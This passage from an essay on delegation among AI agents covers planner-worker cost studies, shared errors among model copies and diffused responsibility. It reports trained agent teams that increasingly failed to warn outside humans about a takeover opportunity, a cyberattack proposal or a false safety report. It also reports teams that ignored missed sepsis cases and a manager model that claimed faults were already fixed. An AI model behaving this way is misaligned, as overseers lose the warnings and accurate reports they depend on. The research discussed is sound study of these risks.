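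The planners in this test acted as scouts. Each ran the original program about seven times, trying different inputs and noting what happened. As the number of scouts rose from two to sixteen, their reports to Sol grew from about 17,000 characters to 75,000, and the score kept rising. Sol then designed the new program and wrote nearly all of the code itself. So the cheap agents were best used to inform the costly one, which both made the decisions and carried them out. This is almost the reverse of a general who plans a campaign and leaves the fighting to others.

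The saving was also limited. A team with Luna scouts cost about 40 percent as much as one with Sol scouts, a 2.5-fold saving. With $k = 20$ and no rework, the formula gives the same saving when 37 percent of steps are costly. The cheaper team also scored lower. The mixed team cost about a third more than Sol working alone, but did a better job.

Samway and colleagues also report that a team of Sol and sixteen Luna scouts scored within 1.4 points (on a 100-point scale) of an all-Sol team at 70 percent lower cost. That comparison appears to be with an all-Sol team that delegated every stage and cost $2.55 a task. An all-Sol team that delegated only planning scored about as well for $1.24, which reduces the mixed team's saving to about 40 percent.

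### A strong manager with a weak worker

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had a costly model plan and a cheap one carry out the plan on 200 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. To solve a problem, the AI has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

The manager, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, could read and write text but had no access to the code. The worker, OpenAI's much weaker GPT-5-mini, could read and edit files and run commands. The manager first sent two or three questions, such as how a function handled missing values, and copies of the worker looked for the answers and reported back. After at most three rounds of this, the manager had to write a plan, ideally with the exact lines to replace. The worker carried it out, and the manager approved the result or sent it back, again for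 at most three rounds.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Strong-model tokens per problem | Weak-model tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 62% | about 6,600 | about 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | about 30,000 | 0 |
| Weak worker, strong reviewer | 53% | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 51% | 0 | about 15,000 |

The manager and worker used more than twice as many tokens as the strong model alone, but most were cheap. If a strong token costs $p$ times as much as a weak one, they save money when

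$$6{,}600\,p + 60{,}000 < 30{,}000\,p$$

which is true when $p$ is more than about 2.6. At $p = 20$ the saving is 3.1. In the terms of the earlier formula, $f$ was 22 percent and $v$ was about 1.2, so even free workers could not have raised the saving above 4.5. At the ratios of 11 and 58 from Epoch AI's estimates, it would be 2.5 and 3.9. These figures are only as good as Liu's token counts, which are estimates from typical prompts and sessions, not billing records.

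The strong manager's 2-point lead over the strong model working alone could easily be luck. Both arrangements faced the same 200 problems, and on a subset of 50 they differed on only five. If they differed equally often on all 200, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, compared with about 4.9 if they had faced different problems. The manager and worker could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 points worse than the strong model alone to 6 points better, so "about as good" is a fair summary. The 11-point improvement over the weak model alone is much harder to attribute to chance.

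That improvement came mostly from direction. When the strong model only reviewed finished work, the team scored just 2 points higher than the weak model alone. Rejecting a bad repair doesn't show the worker where the fault is.

Liu also paired a weak manager with a weak worker. The pair solved 21 of 50 problems and the weak model alone solved 22, which is no real difference, but the pair used about five times as many tokens. The weak manager wrote plausible plans based on wrong diagnoses, and the worker then put its effort into carrying them out.

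A comparison with repeated attempts by the weak model alone would have been useful. At $p = 20$, the strong manager and weak worker together cost as much as nearly 13 such attempts. Some of those might have succeeded where the first one failed, though the system would still have needed a way to pick out the right one.

### Why the studies disagree about cheap execution

Cheap workers wrote the code in both studies, but they did well in Liu's and badly in Samway and colleagues'. Several differences between the studies help explain why.

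The most obvious difference between the studies is the length of the job. A worker in Liu's study made a limited change to a working project, whereas Samway and colleagues asked for a whole program. Suppose every edit has to be right, and a cheap worker gets each one right 98 percent of the time and a strong worker 99.5 percent. For a repair with three edits, the cheap worker succeeds 94 percent of the time and the strong one 98.5 percent. For a program with 100 edits, the cheap worker succeeds 13 percent of the time and the strong one 61 percent. ProgramBench gives partial credit, so the real effect is less drastic, but small differences in reliability still add up over a long job.

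The plans also differed. Liu's manager wrote its plan after several reports on the relevant code, and often gave the exact replacement text. In Samway and colleagues' study, each implementer saw only its own assignment, not the whole task, so it had no equivalent of a commander's intent to guide it. As the team grew from two workers to sixteen, the average assignment shrank from about 1,400 characters to 400. Implementers also rarely ran the original program, so they had little chance to discover what their assignments left out.

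Someone also has to combine the workers' output. In Liu's study, one worker produced one repair to an existing project, but the lead in Samway and colleagues' study had to combine code from several workers. As the number of Luna implementers grew from two to sixteen, their share of the edits rose from 54 to 85 percent. After the last report, the lead ran the original program only five or six times to check the result, whether it was combining two parts or sixteen. In Garicano's formula, the time each worker's questions take limits how many workers a manager can supervise, but this lead took on more workers without checking the combined work any more often.

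Finally, Liu's cheap model was closer in ability to its manager. GPT-5-mini alone solved 51 percent of the problems, against 60 percent for the strong model, while Luna's score was only about two-thirds of Sol's. A good plan can more easily make up for a smaller gap.

Samway and colleagues ran a second test that supports the explanation about plans. In Commit0-Lite, an agent rebuilds a Python library from a skeleton that already contains the file layout, empty functions and tests. With much of the plan supplied, delegating implementation did better than delegating planning or verification in eight of ten settings. But the test had only 16 libraries and one run per setting, and the strongest models already got perfect scores on most of the libraries.

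So a planner that uses a lot of compute, paired with workers that use little, can save compute overall when the plan leaves the workers few hard choices. That is closer to Taylor's planning department than to Moltke's note to the Crown Prince, which left most of the choices to people with years of training. Even so, Liu's workers did better with some freedom. They solved 26 of 50 problems when they had to follow the plan exactly from the start, and 32 when they could adapt it on the first attempt but then had to follow corrections exactly. In one case a worker added a necessary setting that its manager had no information about. Fifty problems is a small sample, and Liu warns that identical setups can differ by ten points on such samples, but the result fits the Army's reasons for allowing initiative.

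Software is also quick to check, because automatic tests can show within minutes whether a repair works. For strategic decisions, which Anthony found hard to appraise, $v$ might be much larger, or the AI might have to skip the checking and accept more mistakes. The strongest models may also not be reliable enough as planners. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

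### The ability to delegate

A model that can do a job can't necessarily delegate it. When Liu let the manager read the code, it often declared that the fault was already fixed instead of sending a worker to investigate. It solved at most one of five trial problems with access to the code, compared with two or three when it could only read reports. In one early run, the manager produced 317 requests for information about a single problem and crashed the system. Liu thinks models have had little practice at briefing others or staying within a brief because developers train them to do whole jobs alone. In the successful version, ordinary program code controlled when exploration stopped and repair began, so the models had less to organize.

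Only strong models delegated reliably in a test by the software company Writer. In *The Harness Effect*, Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) ran six models under the same software and measured how often they completed tasks that required creating other agents and merging their results. Writer's own Palmyra X6 scored 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85. Gemini 3.1 scored 0.70, GLM 5.1 0.58, and two smaller models 0.45 and 0.42.

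The company Writer sells the software it was testing, and its own model came first. The evaluation had only 22 tasks in nine areas, so the delegation scores are based on very few tasks. The models' ranking is more believable than their exact scores.

Samway and colleagues found similar but more mixed results. On 30 of the ProgramBench tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 created only 0.3 workers per task unless the researchers pressed it to use more. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 5.9 points higher when it delegated than when it worked alone, at 2.3 times the cost. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but scored 4 points lower when it did. To benefit from delegation, a model has to be willing to delegate and able to use the workers' results. The change from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 suggests that developers can improve this quickly.

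A weak lead isn't always useless, however. When Luna led a team of Luna scouts, the score rose from 0.374 to about 0.43, for roughly three cents more per task. Liu's weak manager had to diagnose a fault and write instructions for someone else, while Luna only had to send out scouts and use their reports in its own work. Luna is also newer than GPT-5-mini. But Luna with scouts still scored far below Sol alone, and a team of Luna workers led by Terra, the middle model, scored about 10 percent below Sol alone.

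Weak workers were poor at escalating problems too. Samway and colleagues let agents send messages while they worked. About half of Luna's messages failed, usually because Luna got the address wrong or wrote to an agent that didn't exist. When Sol led Luna workers, it answered 16 percent of their questions, compared with 74 percent when its workers were copies of Sol. Most messages were progress reports to a lead that would get the results anyway. Messaging didn't noticeably improve any team's score, and it lowered the all-Luna teams' scores by 4 to 7 points.

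Liu mentions contrary earlier work, in which a weaker lead with stronger workers did 31 percent better on certain benchmarks than a team of equals. That might make sense when the work is easy to divide but each piece is hard. An AI short of compute would gain little from this arrangement, because the stronger model, which uses more compute, would do most of the steps. By contrast, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) supports putting the stronger model first, and reports that results often improve when the stronger agent begins a task and then hands it to a weaker one.

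### One agent or many on the same compute

A team can look good just because it uses more compute. Samway and colleagues' all-strong teams cost three to seven times as much as one strong agent, and all their GPT-5.6 agents used medium reasoning. They didn't report how well Sol would have done alone if it had spent the extra $0.86 per task on more reasoning. Sayed Ali and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that show a similar gap, with single agents using about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about fifteen times as many.

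Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made the fairer comparison in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, keeping the prompts, tools and compute budgets the same and changing only how the agents coordinated. They concluded that models can become capable enough to stop benefiting from collaboration. On a fixed budget, the tokens agents use to brief one another leave fewer for the problem itself, and a strong agent gains less from the briefing because it would have solved more of the problem without it.

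This counts against large teams, but it doesn't rule out using more reasoning for some steps than others. A single agent could think at length before an important step and briefly before the next, without writing instructions for other agents or combining their work. It would also remember why it had chosen its plan. The studies by Liu and by Samway and colleagues provide little evidence about this option, because they varied compute by using different models, not by having one model think for different lengths of time.

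One agent can't do everything, though, because long tasks give it a lot of input to process. Sevilla estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. Each new token therefore took about forty times as much chip time when the input was sixteen times as long. Software that resends the whole history at every step makes this worse, because the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

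Providers reduce the bill by storing text they have already processed and charging about a tenth of the usual price to reuse it. A more direct remedy is to give part of the reading to a worker that starts with an empty record and returns a short summary. In Writer's software, a worker may return at most 8 kilobytes, a page or two of text. This saves compute even if the worker is the same model as the lead, so $k$ can be well above 1 between two copies of one AI because one has a much longer record. The lead then depends on the worker's judgment about which facts belong in the summary, as Moltke the Younger depended on his armies' reports.

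## Which limits of human organizations carry over to copies of one AI

Delegation among people fails because subordinates have their own aims, information gets lost on the way up, some people are less able than others, messages are slow, and everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. Several of these causes seem to disappear if all the agents are copies of one model. A worker agent's summary may still leave out what the lead needs, but for different reasons than a general or a branch manager might have.

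### The case that copies would escape most of these failures

Copies share the same weights, the parameters a developer sets in training. None has a career to protect or a rival to outdo, which is why Patel expected an automated firm to have no agency problem. Without such motives, a copy has little reason to hide bad news, and it couldn't easily do so because other agents can read everything it has written.

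Copies would also be equally skilled. The Prussian army spent years preparing each officer and lost that preparation whenever it lost the officer. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Messages between copies arrive almost instantly. Even diffused responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, looks like a human weakness, since people often hold back to avoid trouble or blame.

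However, each copy's behavior depends on its own instructions and the text it has read so far, called its context, as well as on the shared weights. A copy whose instructions mention only the number of accounts it opens might open accounts that customers didn't ask for, as Wells Fargo bankers did.

### An organization trained on one shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the favorable case. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a language model to work as an organization. A chief executive agent reads the task, makes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. The agents share files and a message board, and any agent can read a teammate's full record. In training, every agent received the same reward for the organization's result, regardless of its own contribution, and a time limit gave the agents a reason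 to work in parallel.

The organization did much better than a single agent on some work. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the score rose from 21.4 to 37.0 percent with eight hires. On programming tests, an organization with eight hires did slightly worse than one agent. Most of the benefit came from using more compute. When Zarov and colleagues made one agent write as many tokens as the organization before submitting an answer, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organization had won. But the single agent took about three times as long, for example 132 minutes per problem instead of 48 on a test of olympiad proofs.

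So organization mainly saved time. It didn't save compute, since on most benchmarks the organization generated four to eight times as many tokens as an ordinary single agent. The researchers also lacked the resources to train a second model only for solo work, and such a model might have closed more of the gap.

Sharing weights wasn't enough to make agents work well together. Two other models, run through the same software without this training, did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks when copies worked as an organization than when one copy worked alone, although unfamiliar tools may have been part of the reason.

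However fast the messages were, coordination also took up 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. Suppose each link between two agents takes up 12 percent of each agent's time. If nine agents all deal with one another, each has eight links and spends 96 percent of its time on them. If they report through a tree, there are only eight links in total, and the average agent spends about 21 percent of its time on them. The measured 30 percent is much closer to the figure for the tree.

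The agents moved toward such a structure during training. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with lead roles rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. These leads were the main builders as well as coordinators. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's, and the chief executive read it 25 times as often. In teams with a lead, the chief executive looked at the other specialists' records 89 percent less than in teams without one. Although the agents could read every record, they learned to read mostly the lead's, because reading takes time. The hierarchy wasn't wholly spontaneous, because the researchers had put a chief executive at the top and the model may have learned the idea of a lead engineer from human writing.

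### Information that stays in separate records

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to test whether groups combine what their members know. Suppose three managers are choosing a site for a warehouse. All three know the same two advantages of site A, and each knows a different advantage of site B that the others don't. Site B has more advantages, but the group can see this only if all three managers share what they alone know. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which human groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew, and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members each had all the facts.

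AI agents have the same difficulty, though perhaps for different reasons. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) concludes that current agents don't reliably combine scattered observations into good joint decisions. It also explains that access to full records doesn't solve this, because developers often divide work among agents when there is too much material for one agent to read, and then there is also too much for the agents to send one another. According to *Consilience* (2026), existing methods work well in the easy case, when the agents already share most of the information.

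An agent can even lose information it once had. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a Stockholm café with a handful of employees. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, blamed the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. When old orders dropped out of that text, the agent forgot them. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Luna, a Claude agent managing a store in San Francisco, dismissed an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna needed a reminder of the policy it had written before the dismissal, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

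### Whose aims the copies share

Training on a common reward made Avalon's agents more helpful to one another. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. Trust didn't increase in other settings. Zarov and colleagues had eight agents play a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a guaranteed prize and a larger one that requires six players to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98 to 56 percent over training. The agents' reasoning became more cautious but no more selfish, and they worried that the others wouldn't join in. In one game four copies cooperated and four didn't, so an agent couldn't count on teammates with the same weights to make the same choice.

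Enforcement helped the agents cooperate, as it helps people. In a game where agents paid into a common fund, those that could punish one another contributed 94 to 97 percent of their money throughout training. Among those that could not, contributions dropped from 81 to 31 percent partway through training and only partly recovered.

A more serious divergence appeared between the organization and the humans above it. The researchers put agents in three situations that called for a warning to people outside the team:

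| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting early in training | Reporting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | None did | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Other agents proposed a cyberattack | None joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| A company wanted engineers to sign a false safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 53%, after a low of 36–38% |

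In most runs the agents still recognized that something was wrong. They refused to take part and discussed it among themselves, but more and more often they told nobody outside the group. The fall in reporting was large and lasting in two scenarios. In the third, it could be chance if we compare only the start and the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this explanation.

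The presidential commission blamed Marshall's managers for much the same thing after the Challenger accident. So agents that share the same aims can still have an agency problem with the people they work for. This problem would not hinder an AI population pursuing harmful ends of its own, but it could seriously harm people who rely on an AI organization for warnings.

### Problems that are nobody's job

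Responsibility can diffuse without blame or laziness. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine copies to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so meeting the 95 percent target meant catching at least 27. Treating only those 27 and sending everyone else home would cost $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide how to balance safety against cost.

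In the teams, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6.

Catching fewer cases could be a reasonable tradeoff, because the teams also spent less, but many teams hadn't deliberately chosen it. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When agents did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Similarly, Kluck and Bülow were each responsible for their own army at the Marne, and nobody nearby was responsible for the gap between the two armies.

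Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Averaged over five models, the improvements over the plain team were:

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, discovery and attempted fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 | 62% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Single agent, no team | 24 | 84% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
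| Group chat | about 13, possibly by chance | 74% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, stated the safety requirements. It made the coders more cautious but didn't lead them to test more. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system or requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager. Responsibility seems to have worked only when one agent had it along with the power to act.

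The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the results are solid evidence that the arrangements caused the improvements on this task. The shares in the last column are weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't control which teams tested their programs. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the same behaviors explained much less of them. All the models came from Anthropic.

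In one scenario from the Avalon experiments, two of eight crew members had to leave so that the air would last for the others. By the end of training, 2 of 30 crews drew lots, but most of the agents drawn declined to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

### A supervisor with the same judgment

A company might hope to catch such problems by adding a manager. Anthropic tried this with a small shop in its San Francisco office, run by an agent called Claudius. The shop had lost money in the first phase of the experiment, so in the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

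Discounts fell by about 80 percent. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, though both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

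Procedures helped more than Cash did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices and promised waits went up but became more realistic. The research gave Claudius facts it had lacked, whereas Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model. Another agent, for custom clothing, also did well, and Anthropic attributed this partly to its clearly separate role. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the effect of each change is uncertain.

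These results come from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which are now old. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the machine much better. But Petersson was describing his own company's product, and another Andon Labs agent lost track of orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made when about 25 journalists sent it dozens of requests at once. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test, begun on 30 November 2026, in which three of the newest models started 15 businesses and lost money on all of them. The models could create sub-agents, but few human founders make a profit in 77 hours either, so this is weak evidence about delegation.

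Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, isolated the effect of a manager's authority to send work back for revision. Each team combined different models rather than copies of one. For each of 43 laptops, two teams with the same models in the same roles wrote a report for the business. One team's manager could send work back, while the other's could only comment. This authority raised token use by 51.5 percent and lowered the average usefulness score from about 4.7 to 4.6 out of 5.

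That difference is small, and the judges were AI models. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed. The drafts are more convincing evidence, because the two teams' reports were alike before revision, and writers told to revise kept most of the text and added words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues conclude that this kind of authority is worthwhile only when the manager can verify the work. Their experiment better supports the claim that it isn't worthwhile when the manager can't verify the work than the claim that it is when the manager can, because the checkable facts in the reports were already almost perfect and left the manager nothing to correct.

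### When every copy makes the same mistake

Cash missed the onion law, as one would expect of a copy of Claudius. In the earlier example based on Sah and Stiglitz's model, a second, independent reviewer cut the share of bad projects passed from 20 percent to 4 percent. A copy that always made the same mistakes as the first reviewer would leave it at 20 percent.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how close real copies come to this. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player followed one of two private conventions for reading hints, and models had to work out which from the opening moves of 250 games. Three copies judged each player separately. The researchers then calculated how many independent observers the three were worth:

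$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln P(\text{all three wrong})}{\ln P(\text{one wrong})}$$

The result is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. For players about whom the models had some evidence:

| Three observers | One wrong | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured | Worth in independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 3.4% | 16% | 1.64 |
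| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0.15% | 9% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 1.48 |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus failed together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. Some players were hard for every model to read. The more accurate Claude models also had their own blind spots, which all their copies shared. A team of different Claude models did slightly better than the Opus copies, although its members were less accurate individually.

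People also err together. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and three people labeling pictures were all wrong 39 times as often. A mixed human staff therefore catches fewer mistakes than it would if its members erred independently, though the researchers consider the pattern milder in people. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than others did. Those who could see their teammates' forecasts did share more, although the teams may not have formed at random. Letting copies of an AI read one another's records helps them combine information but may also spread mistakes.

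Evidence is mixed on whether combining different models avoids the shared errors of copies. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) found little sign of shared errors between models from different companies on three of four tasks. But on one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and more accurate models had more errors in common even when different companies had made them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between copies and at 0.37 to 0.60 between different models. Mixing models makes errors more independent but often means including weaker models, and in that study's more than 18,000 comparisons, no mixed team was significantly better than the best team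 of copies.

Giving copies different roles doesn't require a second model, but it is a less dependable way to make their errors independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" on the same team had correlations between 0.67 and 0.93. The correlation between a "skeptic" and the advocate was much lower on some datasets, falling to 0.29, but it was 0.98 on another.

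Shared errors can also be useful. Suppose an attack works only if the commanders of two columns both interpret an order correctly, and each does so 80 percent of the time. Independent commanders will both be right 64 percent of the time, while perfect copies will both be right 80 percent, because they misread the same orders. Copies are therefore better suited to work in which every part has to fit together than to checking one another.

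### What better models may change

Some of these failures look temporary. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave too much away because it was trained to be helpful, and developers can train a shopkeeper differently. Agents that can take in more text should forget fewer orders. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward reporting to outsiders, which may reverse the decline they found.

Information is scattered because work is divided. A better model can take in more and choose better what to pass on. But if a task is still too large for one agent, the agents that split it will each know things the others don't, and sharing that knowledge will take tokens.

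It is unclear whether diffused responsibility becomes less of a problem as models get stronger. On the sepsis task, the team's disadvantage was 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, and 35 to 59 points for the three stronger ones. On the news recommender, the disadvantage was smallest for the strongest model, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Developers can't assume that the next model will solve the problem, but they can already name a safety lead.

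Greater accuracy reduces shared errors too slowly to make copies good checks on one another. A shortage of compute also brings back unequal skill, because a copy that reasons for 200 tokens will often judge worse than one with the same weights that reasons for 20,000. The careful copy can probably correct the others' hasty mistakes, but it may not correct a blind spot they all share. When Beaumaster and Schrater set Opus 5.5 to its maximum reasoning effort on 125 games, it used 13 times as many tokens and was no more accurate about the players it had evidence on. Three copies were still worth only 1.10 independent observers. The test covered only one kind of judgment, but where the result holds, a planner that uses a lot of compute will approve the same mistakes that copies using less compute make.
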